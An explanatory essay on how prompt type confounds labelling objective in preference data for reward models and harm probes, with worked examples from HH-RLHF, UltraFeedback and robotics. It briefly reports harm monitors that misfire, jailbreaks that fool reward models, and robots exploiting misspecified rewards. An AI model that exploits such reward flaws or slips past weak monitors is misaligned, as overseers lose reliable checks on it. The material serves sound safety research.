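# Confounding in Learned Representations for Preference Modelling and Harm Measurement

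## Preference data, reward models and the problem of prompt type

Developers use learned scores to train and check language models. A reward model is meant to give higher scores to responses that people would prefer, and developers train the language model to write responses that score well. A harm classifier is meant to give higher scores to texts that are more likely to be harmful, and developers use it to screen requests and compare models. Both are statistical models fitted to labelled examples, so their scores can also reflect other features that happened to correlate with the labels in those examples.

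Confounding in preference data often comes from the prompts. A training set may combine ordinary requests for help, where labellers judged how helpful each response was, with attempts to elicit harmful output, where they judged how harmless it was. The kind of request (the prompt type) is then correlated with the standard of judgment (the objective). A score fitted to such data can look accurate while depending largely on the prompt type.

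### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers usually train language models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that predicts the choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses with a higher predicted reward. Each preference record holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. The labeller may be a person or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, a carefully prompted language model. In either case, the labels are not ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as judgments that people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable labellers may disagree.

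Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y) - r(x,y')]}}$$

Suppose one response scores 2.3 and the other 1.3. The difference is 1, so the probability that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 also give 0.73, because the formula depends only on the difference.

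Fitting means choosing the model's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if they chose the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and warns against treating a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality.

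Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward cancels out of the formula and leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Lowering the scores of all responses to a suspicious prompt by the same amount therefore doesn't improve a reward model's predictions. Prompt type can affect these predictions only by changing how the responses score relative to each other. For example, a refusal may raise the reward after one kind of prompt and lower it after another.

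### Encoders, heads and probes

A reward model has two parts, an encoder and a prediction head. The encoder turns a text into a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, called the text's representation. The prediction head turns that vector into a score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical design, which adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of a 72-billion-parameter language model and trains the combined model on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The linear predictor only computes a weighted sum, so nearly all the computation happens in the encoder. Training adjusts both the encoder and the head, so the representation comes to contain whatever information helped predict the labels.

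A reward model can have several heads that share one encoder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar build one with a head for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Sharing the encoder lets each objective benefit from the other's data, but if the encoder confounds prompt type with response quality in its representation, both heads receive that representation.

Reward models are also used to evaluate the training they guide. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, trains one reward model to score each response separately and another to compare two responses. It uses the first to guide reinforcement learning and both to compute win rates when evaluating the result. The second model gives some protection against a policy that exploits quirks of the first, but much less against a fault in the preference data, because both models are trained on the same data.

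A harm probe uses an existing language model without retraining it. The builder picks a layer, records the vector of activations that the layer produces for each text, and fits a small classifier that predicts harmfulness from the vector. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) uses a vector of 4,096 numbers from Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. The weights define one direction in 4,096-dimensional space, and a text's score depends only on how far along that direction it lies.

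Probes need little extra computation because they use activations that the language model computes anyway. This is a large part of their appeal to Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), who developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now runs such probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. However, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Researchers have also begun to use probes as a training signal, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). A flaw in the probe can then affect the model itself as well as the assessment of it.

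Prompt type can confound a harm probe more directly than a reward model. A reward model is trained to compare two responses to the same prompt, so effects that depend only on the prompt cancel. A harm probe scores one text at a time, so they don't. If most harmful examples in the training data come from one type of prompt, the probe can give every prompt of that type a higher score and be right most of the time.

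### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), a widely used public data set of comparisons between model responses, shows how prompt type and objective come to coincide. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers held conversations with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker wrote a message, saw two possible responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there.

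The workers did this under two sets of instructions. For the helpfulness data, they asked for advice or help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to get the model to misbehave (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* response, so the response they rejected is treated as the better one in training. Anthropic largely let the workers judge by intuition what counted as "helpful" or "harmful". When its researchers later judged a sample, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

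Labellers judged red-teaming prompts only for harmlessness and ordinary prompts, such as cooking questions, only for helpfulness. Prompt type and objective are therefore completely confounded. The match rate (ρ), which is the share of examples whose prompt type is the one usually paired with the labeller's objective, is 1.0. At 0.5, prompt type and objective would be unrelated.

The two parts also differ in other ways. Anthropic gathered the data in three rounds, using better models in the later ones. The first round had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, but the later rounds added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 from red-teaming, so almost all responses from the better models are in the helpfulness part. The labellers differed too. A core group of about 30 workers received tasks regularly, while a second, larger pool did mainly red-teaming. The chosen response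 also continued the conversation, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while red-teaming conversations, where workers chose the more harmful response, tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues came to regret having workers choose the more harmful response because it left the data with few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, and they advised others to have workers pick the better response instead.

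In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the resulting data. An automatic topic search found only one topic shared by the helpful and harmless parts, generic exchanges between a person and an assistant. The helpful part covered cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, and contained many slurs and words about crime. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part, and "American" and "young" more often in the helpful part. A model fitted to these data can therefore use many cues to tell the parts apart without judging any response.

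Bai and colleagues' own experiments show that prompt type is easy to recover from a language model's activations, so a head or probe trained on those activations could use it. They tried to separate red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts by measuring how far each prompt's activations lay from those of the helpfulness data. With no red-teaming examples to learn from, the best version reached an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning that a random red-teaming prompt looked more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. Ten examples raised the AUROC to 0.94.

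It is harder to say whether reward models do use prompt type. Bai and colleagues suggested that a reward model trained on both parts of the data may in effect classify each example first and then score it accordingly. Their models trained on one part alone did much worse than chance on the other, so the two objectives must often conflict, and a model fitted to both needs some signal of which one applies. The prompt always provides that signal when the match rate is 1.0.

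### Confounding and its neighbours

A confounder influences both which texts a labeller sees and how the labeller judges them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use medical experts as an example. Suppose that the users of an assistant write their own prompts and then choose between two responses, and that some of them are doctors. Expertise is a confounder here because doctors ask more specialised questions, which draw responses full of medical terms, and also like such responses more than lay readers do. A reward model that receives only the text will learn that technical answers to technical questions are preferred. This is true of the data, but it is a poor guide to what a patient would prefer after pasting in a line from a laboratory report and asking what it means.

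In HH-RLHF, the objective plays the same role as expertise in this example. A worker's task determined both which prompts the worker wrote and the standard for choosing between the responses. The objective can at least be looked up for each record, based on which part of the data set the record belongs to. But knowing the objective does not supply the missing judgments, and the formal conditions for learning causal effects from such data require that every relevant combination of text features and objective can occur.

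People often confuse confounding with another fault, in which a model relies on the wrong feature because two features occur together in the examples. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) gives a clear example from simulated robotics. In the training data for a pushing task, the floor was blue whenever the robot's behaviour was preferred and grey whenever it was not. A reward model could fit those data perfectly using only the floor colour, and the researchers tested for this by swapping the colours. This fault does not depend on differences between labellers. In text, length and formatting are familiar examples of such misidentified causes.

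People may also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly pleases the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. The paper proves that standard preference learning ranks responses by how often they win comparisons, regardless of how much is at stake for the people who prefer the losing response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, has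 the same problem.

Assigning prompts to labellers at random would help distinguish these problems. It would remove confounding, because labellers' aims would no longer affect which prompts they judge. Rich and poor students would still disagree about the Pell Grant, however, and if longer answers also tend to be more complete, a reward model could still learn to reward length instead of completeness.

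HH-RLHF has all of these problems. Anthropic assigned the tasks in a way that ties prompt type to objective, a reward model may then rely on prompt type where it should rely on the response, and some responses are judged differently under the two objectives. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat the objective in HH-RLHF as "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, and they put it in the same class as differences between people. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make a finer distinction, because the objective also determined which prompts people judged. Their distinction is more useful for building a score, because a method that models disagreement over a given response does not fill in combinations of prompt and objective that nobody judged.

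### Two practical questions

A reward model needs to work even when the type of prompt does not indicate which objective applies. This is common in use, where people wrap harmful requests in ordinary writing tasks or ask innocent questions in alarming words. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF preferred the harmful answer to the safe one in 25.1% of cases. One trained only on the helpful part did so in 52.4%, and one trained only on the harmless part in 3.7%, though that last model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers attribute the problem to combining two objectives in a single score. But jailbreaks differ from ordinary prompts in many ways, so the result does not isolate the effect of prompt type. A sharper test needs crossed examples,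 which pair a type of prompt with the objective that does not usually accompany it. Researchers have since made some by adding synthetic labels to HH-RLHF.

A harm score may not measure harm at all. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the red-teaming prompts in HH-RLHF include a question about what one might write with alphabet soup, so a classifier trained by labelling all of those prompts harmful would learn to treat that question as harmful. Labelling the preferred responses harmless would be no safer. Of about 4,200 preferred responses that they read, 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations, 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, and 43.7% were harmful, though less so than the alternative.

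A high benchmark score does not show that a probe detects harm rather than the wording associated with it. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 99% on one standard set of harmful and harmless texts and of 83% and 84% on two others. But Tsatsos observes that the harmful and harmless examples in most collections of harmful requests use visibly different words, and that a classifier that sees only the words does almost as well as a probe. When Tsatsos tested probes on benign requests that sound harmful, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the requests as unsafe.

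## Working out what the data can identify

Before choosing a method for removing the influence of prompt type, a builder needs to know whether the data can identify what people want. A quantity is identifiable if the data, combined with stated assumptions, are compatible with only one value of it. More examples reduce random error, but they can't distinguish between two accounts of people's preferences that predict exactly the same data.

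The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses 20 imaginary heart patients to show how much a causal conclusion depends on assumptions. Of the 13 who received a transplant, 7 died (54%), against 3 of the 7 who did not (43%), so transplants look harmful. But 9 of the 13 transplant patients were already in critical condition, against 3 of the 7 others. Among critical patients, two thirds died with or without a transplant, and among the rest a quarter did. The transplants therefore had no effect, provided the two groups did not differ in anything else that affects survival. If the transplant patients were also frailer in some unrecorded way, the transplants saved lives, but we cannot tell from these 20 records whether they were frailer.

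### The causal graph

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar apply this reasoning to preference data. They treat a prompt $x$ and a pair of responses $(y, y')$ as the treatment and the labeller's choice as the outcome. Each labeller has a potential choice for every possible prompt and pair, written $L(x; y, y')$, which is 1 if the labeller would prefer $y$ and 0 if they would prefer $y'$. The data contain only each labeller's choices for the prompts and pairs they saw. Predicting a preference for a new text is the same kind of problem as predicting how a patient would have fared under a treatment they never received.

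Their causal graph has the following arrows, where $C$ is the labeller's objective, $X$ the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ the responses, $R$ and $R'$ the rewards that the labeller privately assigns, and $L$ the recorded choice:

$$C \to X \to (Y, Y'), \qquad (C, X, Y) \to R, \qquad (C, X, Y') \to R', \qquad (R, R') \to L$$

The objective $C$ is a confounder because it has arrows to both the prompt $X$ and the rewards $R$ and $R'$. Assigning prompts at random would remove the arrow from $C$ to $X$ but leave those from $C$ to $R$ and $R'$.

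A similar graph, with one text in place of the pair, describes harm labels. Suppose one team gathers attacks on a chatbot and labels them strictly, while another gathers everyday conversations and labels them leniently. The choice of team then influences both the texts and the labels, as the objective does in preference data.

### Three conditions on the data

Three conditions are enough to turn observed choices into predictions of potential ones.

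Consistency requires that the recorded label be the choice the labeller would make when given that prompt and pair. The record must therefore contain the text the labeller saw, and the question must have had one clear meaning. HH-RLHF may not fully meet this condition, because red-teaming workers were asked to pick the more harmful response, and they might not always have picked the other one if asked which was better. Bai and colleagues also report that Anthropic kept only comparisons where the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. The remaining labels therefore come from clearer choices than a random sample would contain, and reward differences fitted to them are probably too large for pairs in general.

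Unconfoundedness requires that the people who judged a given prompt and pair have the same preferences, on average, as everyone the score is meant to represent. Formally, $L(x; y, y')$ must be independent of $(X, Y, Y')$. Random assignment of prompts guarantees this, but letting users write their own prompts and rate the replies does not. If the analysis takes the objective into account, independence need only hold among labellers with the same objective. This weaker condition is still demanding, since a difference in taste between the two pools of workers behind HH-RLHF, for example, could confound the data even among workers with the same instructions.

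The last condition, overlap, requires that every prompt and pair have some chance of appearing. When the analysis accounts for the objective, this must be true for each objective separately.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar combine the conditions in two steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y')] = \mathbb{E}[L(x;y,y') \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y'] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X=x, Y=y, Y'=y']$$

The left-hand side is the share of all labellers who would prefer $y$. Unconfoundedness makes this equal to the share among labellers who saw the pair, and overlap ensures that such labellers exist. Consistency means that their recorded choices are their potential choices. The right-hand side is a frequency that anyone with enough data could count.

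The Bradley-Terry formula then turns this frequency $p$ into a difference in reward, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The data identify only this difference, not the two rewards.

### From texts to features

Overlap between exact texts is useless in practice. Preference data sets rarely repeat a combination of a prompt and two responses, and usually only one person judges each combination. A reward model also has to score texts that nobody has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add two assumptions about features of the texts.

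Latent sufficiency is the assumption that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. Some of these features, written $Z^X$, depend only on the prompt, such as its topic or the type of task. Others, written $Z^T$, depend on the response or on how it relates to the prompt, such as length, factual correctness and whether it follows the instructions. Two texts with the same features must then have the same reward, even if their wording differs.

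Political scientists who experiment with texts need a similar assumption, that the features they have coded include everything in the text that affects the reader's response. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of a candidate's military service, which a biography can mention or omit in many different ways. Researchers can usually decide at random who reads which biography, but they cannot vary military service without changing words that may have effects of their own.

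Latent overlap replaces overlap between texts with overlap between features: every combination of $Z^X$, $Z^T$ and the other response's features $Z'^T$ must have some chance of occurring. With the objective taken into account, the condition is

$$0 < P(Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z'^T = z'^T \mid C = c) < 1$$

for every combination of features and every objective $c$. Under these assumptions, the earlier argument works with features in place of texts. The expected choice for a new prompt and pair equals the average choice among past examples with the same features, so a reward model can generalise to texts that it has never seen.

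Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. Work-related prompts mostly draw formal replies, so data on informal replies to them are scarce. Complete answers tend to be long, so few are succinct. The encoder also has to learn the right features, because no one specifies them in advance. Dropping a causal feature biases the estimates, and keeping a spurious one lets the reward model rely on it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite theoretical work showing that learning causal features generally requires some labels beyond the outcome itself.

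Latent overlap concerns the features that affect the reward, which may not include prompt type. Accuracy and politeness vary in both parts of HH-RLHF. If only these features mattered for helpfulness, a model that represented nothing else could also predict helpfulness on red-teaming prompts. But some relevant features occur almost entirely in one part. Workers who asked ordinary questions, such as how to cook something, rarely received instructions for a crime, so the data contain almost no judgments of how *helpful* such instructions are. A better encoder can help when the relevant features vary in both parts, but it can't make up for missing judgments.

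### Recorded and unrecorded objectives

Confounding and missing overlap are different problems that often occur together. Which one a builder faces depends on whether the data include each labeller's objective.

In a hypothetical case, labellers choose between a response that complies with a request and one that refuses. Those judging helpfulness prefer the compliant response 80% of the time, and those judging harmlessness prefer it 20% of the time. For simplicity, these rates are the same for ordinary and red-teaming prompts. The two kinds of labeller are equally common, as are the two kinds of prompt. The table shows how often labellers prefer the compliant response at three match rates.

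| Match rate (ρ) | Ordinary prompts, objectives pooled | Red-teaming prompts, objectives pooled | Red-teaming prompts, helpfulness labellers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 26% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 20% | no data |

Prompt type affects nobody's preferences in this example, and the labellers as a whole would split evenly on either kind of prompt. The pooled columns show what a builder sees when nobody recorded the objective. At a match rate of 0.9, people seem to want compliance after ordinary prompts and refusal after red-teaming prompts. The difference between 74% and 26% is confounding bias. The same percentages could come from labellers who all judge by one standard and whose preferences do depend on prompt type. The pooled data cannot distinguish these explanations, however many examples there are, so the effect of prompt type is not identifiable.

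Conditioning on the objective removes this bias, provided that the data include the objective and nothing else confounds them. The last column gives the correct 80% at a match rate of 0.9, although the estimate is less precise because only a tenth of the red-teaming examples contribute to it. At 1.0 no examples contribute, so there is no estimate. The remaining problem is missing overlap. The necessary judgments are absent from the data, and no statistical correction can replace them without a further assumption about how preferences carry over from one kind of prompt to another. A builder who uses HH-RLHF with the objective attached to each record faces this problem. Reward models that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained in this way did little better than chance on crossed examples.

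If the data do not record the objective, both problems remain. Even with randomised prompts, a pooled score would rank responses by how often they win comparisons, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify with the Borda count voting rule. When prompt type is correlated with the objective, this count also weights the two groups differently depending on the prompt.

The remedy depends on which of the two problems a builder has. If records are missing, the builder needs to find out what labellers were trying to judge, perhaps from their instructions or stated reasons. If overlap is missing, the builder needs to collect new judgments.

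### Prompt effects that cancel

Prompt effects cancel out of the Bradley-Terry formula when the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the response features and a part that depends only on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = f_1(z^T) + f_2(z^X)$$

Subtracting the rewards of two responses to the same prompt removes the second part:

$$R(x,y) - R(x,y') = f_1(z^T) - f_1(z'^T)$$

The usual form of RLHF rewards a language model for high scores and penalises it for drifting too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that reward functions that differ only in this second part also lead to the same optimal language model under this form of RLHF, so this kind of error in a reward model does no harm in that setting either.

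Prompt type can therefore mislead a reward model only through an interaction, in which the value of some response feature depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect such interactions to be typical and give conciseness as an example. A summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, but either can be too terse or too long. They write the reward as $\beta(z^T - \gamma)^2$, where $z^T$ is the conciseness of the response and $\gamma$ is the ideal conciseness for the task. $\beta$ must be negative for the reward to peak at $\gamma$.

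Suppose $\beta$ is −10 for both tasks and the ideal conciseness is 0.8 for summaries and 0.3 for creative writing. Compare a response with conciseness 0.7 to one with 0.4. As summaries, their rewards are −0.1 and −1.6, a difference of 1.5, so about 82% of labellers prefer the more concise one. As creative writing, the rewards swap and only about 18% prefer it. A model that ignored the type of task would have to predict the same preference rate for both. If busy editors had judged all the summaries in the training data and patient readers all the stories, a model trained on that data could not separate the effect of the task on the preference for short answers from the effect of the reader's patience.

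In HH-RLHF, the most obvious interaction is between prompt type and refusal, where a model may learn to value refusals only after red-teaming prompts. This is sensible when the prompt makes refusal appropriate. But if the prompt only reveals which objective the labeller was given, the model has learned an interaction that reflects how tasks were assigned.

Harm scores lack this protection, so even a constant shift in the scores for one prompt type changes which texts cross the threshold. The training data for a harm probe therefore need harmful and harmless examples *within* each prompt type, even if prompt type does not interact with any other variable.

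### Two correlated causes in UltraFeedback

Overlap can also exist but be too thin to be useful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of thin overlap in an experiment with two features that both affect the reward. They used the data set from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 instructions with four responses each. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. To create overlap between style and quality, Cui and colleagues drew the responses from 17 language models and included weaker and stronger models from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not always go with good or bad answers. Truthfulness and instruction-following still have a correlation of 0.63 across the data set.

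The experimenters replaced real preferences with a formula. The reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and the response with the higher reward won, with ties broken at random. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. They fixed the correlation κ between the two responses' difference in truthfulness and their difference in instruction-following at 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, with one value per set. They trained the reward models on the texts and the winners, but never gave them the scores. Each model was a small neural network on top of fixed representations from Llama-3-8B, trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss and three random seeds.

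Only some comparisons provide evidence about how much each feature matters. If one response is both more truthful and better at following instructions, it wins under any positive weights. Suppose instead that response A scores 5 for truthfulness and 3 for instruction-following, while B scores 3 and 4. With the true weights of 0.25 for truthfulness and 0.75 for instruction-following, B wins by 3.75 to 3.5. With equal weights, A would win by 4 to 3.5. The label on this pair is evidence about the weights because the two features favour different responses.

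If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \kappa}{\pi}$$

The share of cases in which the features point in opposite directions falls from half at κ = 0, where they are unrelated, to zero at κ = 1. It falls slowly at first and then steeply. At κ = 0.9, for example, arcsin(κ)/π is about 0.36, so the share is 0.5 − 0.36, or 14%. The formula is only approximate for the real data because UltraFeedback scores are whole numbers with many ties.

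The researchers tested each model on two sets of 15,000 new comparisons. The first set had the same κ as in training. In the second, the two features always favoured different responses, which gave the features a correlation of −0.8.

| κ in training | Share of informative pairs | Approximate number in 15,000 | Accuracy, same κ | Accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 7,500 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
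| 0.3 | 40% | 6,000 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 4,400 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 2,200 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data stayed near 68%, so an ordinary held-out test would hardly have revealed the problem. On the shifted data, accuracy fell by 6.7 points as κ rose from 0 to 0.9. Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the shifted data contain only the harder pairs. Even the model trained at κ = 0 did 4.8 points worse on them. Real use would rarely consist entirely of such conflicting pairs, so the experiment is more a stress test than a forecast. But the correlation in the full data set, 0.63, is already high enough for the loss to be considerable. By the formula, only about 28% of the pairs in that data set would be informative.

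None of these training sets violated overlap outright. As the researchers point out, each would have identified both weights with unlimited data. Accuracy fell because a sample of 15,000 contains so few informative pairs. At κ = 1 there would be no informative pairs, and more data of the same kind would not help. The match rate works the same way. At 0.9, a builder can make up for scarce crossed examples by collecting more data, but at 1.0 there are no crossed examples, so the builder has to collect a different kind of data.

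### Overlap inside the representation

A learned representation can remove overlap that exists in the features. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which an analyst estimates the effect of a text's tone while adjusting for the entire text. Because the text determines the tone, the probability of a polite tone given the text is either 0 or 1, and the analyst has no comparable texts with a different tone. The paper proposes a representation that discards enough of the text to restore overlap while keeping enough to adjust for confounding.

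Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) quantify the problem in *The Confounder Trap*. They consider questions such as whether positive reviews increase sales, where product category affects both review tone and sales. An encoder that reads the full review will pick up words like "loved" and "hated" along with the category, so positive and negative reviews will occupy separate regions of the representation. Let $R_b$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting from the representation whether a review is positive or negative. For any margin α between 0 and ½, the share of reviews for which both labels have a probability of at least α is at most $R_b/\alpha$. This is because even the best classifier errs on each such review with probability at least α, so a larger share would push its overall error above $R_b$.

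The same bound applies to preference data if the groups are the two objectives. A builder can train a classifier to predict the objective from the reward model's representation and measure its error on new examples. If the error is 1%, then at most 10% of texts have at least a 10% chance of each objective. For the rest, the model has little basis for learning how the less likely objective would apply.

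If the representation reveals prompt type perfectly but contains no other clue to the objective, the lowest possible error in predicting the objective is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the match rate. At a match rate of 0.9, that is 10%. A much lower error means that the representation contains other clues. In HH-RLHF, one might be the quality of the writing, since almost all responses from Anthropic's better models are in the helpfulness part. But a low error does not prove that the encoder is at fault, because features that matter may also differ between the groups. Neubrander and colleagues therefore warn against erasing everything that predicts the group.

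### Causal confusion in reward learning

Robotics researchers studied reward models that rely on the wrong features before the problem became prominent for language models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The models predicted 93% to 98% of new preferences correctly, yet robots trained on them did badly. In a task where a robot feeds a patient, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to reward a lower *signed* distance between spoon and mouth, so moving the spoon behind the head received a higher reward than feeding the patient. The robot succeeded in 60% of trials, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the figures were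 1% and 97%, respectively.

This was a failure of overlap. The training data had almost no examples of a spoon behind the head, and reinforcement learning led the robot there because the predicted reward was high. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows this limit formally, in that even unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour leave the reward undetermined for steps that cannot occur in those fragments.

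*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses small grid worlds to reproduce such errors. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

### Other routes to identification

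The five assumptions are sufficient for identification but not necessary, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge. Data from several sources can sometimes replace overlap within one source. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives conditions under which a model can recover the causal features (those that determine the reward), up to a recoding that loses no information. The sources must differ only in how the spurious features arise, and the causal features must relate to the reward in the same way in all of them.

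An experiment in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* shows why this can help. In four simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red in two tasks and blue in the other two. A reward model trained only on the picking task, where the larger cube was red, was 98% accurate with the original colours and 54% accurate after the researchers swapped them. Training one model on all four tasks raised accuracy with swapped colours to 71%. Across the four tasks, size predicted the right choice but colour did not. However, the model also had more data, which may explain some of the improvement, and it could still learn a separate colour rule for each task.

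The helpful and harmless parts of HH-RLHF do not meet the condition on sources. They differ in their prompts, but also in what the labellers were judging, so the relation between a response's features and its reward changes from one part to the other. Several sets of helpfulness judgments, collected from different kinds of prompts, would come closer to meeting the condition.

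## Testing a reward model on prompts paired with the other objective

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data has the same match rate between prompt type and objective. If prompt type almost always indicates the objective in training, it does so in testing too, and a reward model that relies on prompt type will pass. Crossed examples, which pair a prompt with the other objective, can reveal this reliance because their prompt type indicates the wrong objective.

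### A two-by-two example

Suppose every comparison is between a detailed response and a brief one, and detail is good under helpfulness and bad under harmlessness. The correct rule is to prefer the detailed response whenever the objective is helpfulness. A shortcut is to ignore the objective and prefer the detailed response whenever the prompt is ordinary.

| Prompt type | Objective | Kind of example | Correct rule prefers | Shortcut prefers |
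|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | Matched | Detailed | Detailed |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | Crossed | Brief | Detailed |
| Red-teaming | Helpfulness | Crossed | Detailed | Brief |
| Red-teaming | Harmlessness | Matched | Brief | Brief |

The shortcut is right on every matched example and wrong on every crossed one, so its accuracy on the training data equals the match rate ρ. At ρ = 1.0, the shortcut and the correct rule both fit the training data perfectly, so the data cannot distinguish them.

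The training loss shows how the pressure to learn the correct rule fades. A model that follows the shortcut does best by giving its choice a probability of ρ, which makes its average loss

$$-\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

Without the correct rule, the loss is 0.69 at a match rate (ρ) of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It falls to 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. The correct rule can bring the loss close to zero at any match rate, so switching to it reduces the loss less as ρ rises, and not at all when ρ is 1.0.

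A fitted model can also blend the two rules. Let $c$ be 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, $t$ be 1 for ordinary prompts and −1 for red-teaming prompts, and $d$ be 1 for a detailed response and −1 for a brief one. Suppose the model learns the reward

$$r = d\,(ac + bt)$$

The term with $t$ multiplies a feature of the response, so it does not cancel between the two responses. The prediction depends on $a + b$ for matched examples, where $c = t$, and on $a - b$ for crossed examples, where $t = -c$. Data with a match rate of 1.0 therefore contain no information about $a - b$. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would favour $a = b$ here and give both responses in a crossed pair the same reward. Other training choices could produce any crossed accuracy from 0% to 100%, regardless of what people prefer.

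### Running the test

A builder can run the test in five steps:

1. Gather pairs of responses to both types of prompt, and have labellers judge each pair under both objectives.
2. Set aside a test set, keeping all comparisons from one conversation together. A conversation in HH-RLHF typically contains about four comparisons, according to Bai and colleagues, so splitting the comparisons at random would put parts of the same conversation in both sets.
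3. Build several training sets of equal size with match rates from 0.5 to 1.0. For each pair, use the label for the usual objective with probability ρ and the label for the other objective otherwise. Keep the mix of prompt types the same throughout.
4. Train the same kind of model on each set, with several random seeds, and tell the model which objective applies to each example.
5. Report accuracy on matched and crossed test examples separately.

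The fourth step requires a model that takes the objective into account. A model that doesn't will rank each pair the same way under both objectives. If the objectives favour different responses, that ranking is right under one and wrong under the other, so the model's matched and crossed accuracies on such pairs add up to 100%.

Separate reporting matters because overall accuracy is a weighted average:

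$$A = \rho A_{\text{matched}} + (1-\rho) A_{\text{crossed}}$$

Suppose a model is 70% accurate on matched examples and no better than chance on crossed ones. If 90% of the examples are matched, its overall accuracy is 68%, only two points below that of a model that scores 70% on both.

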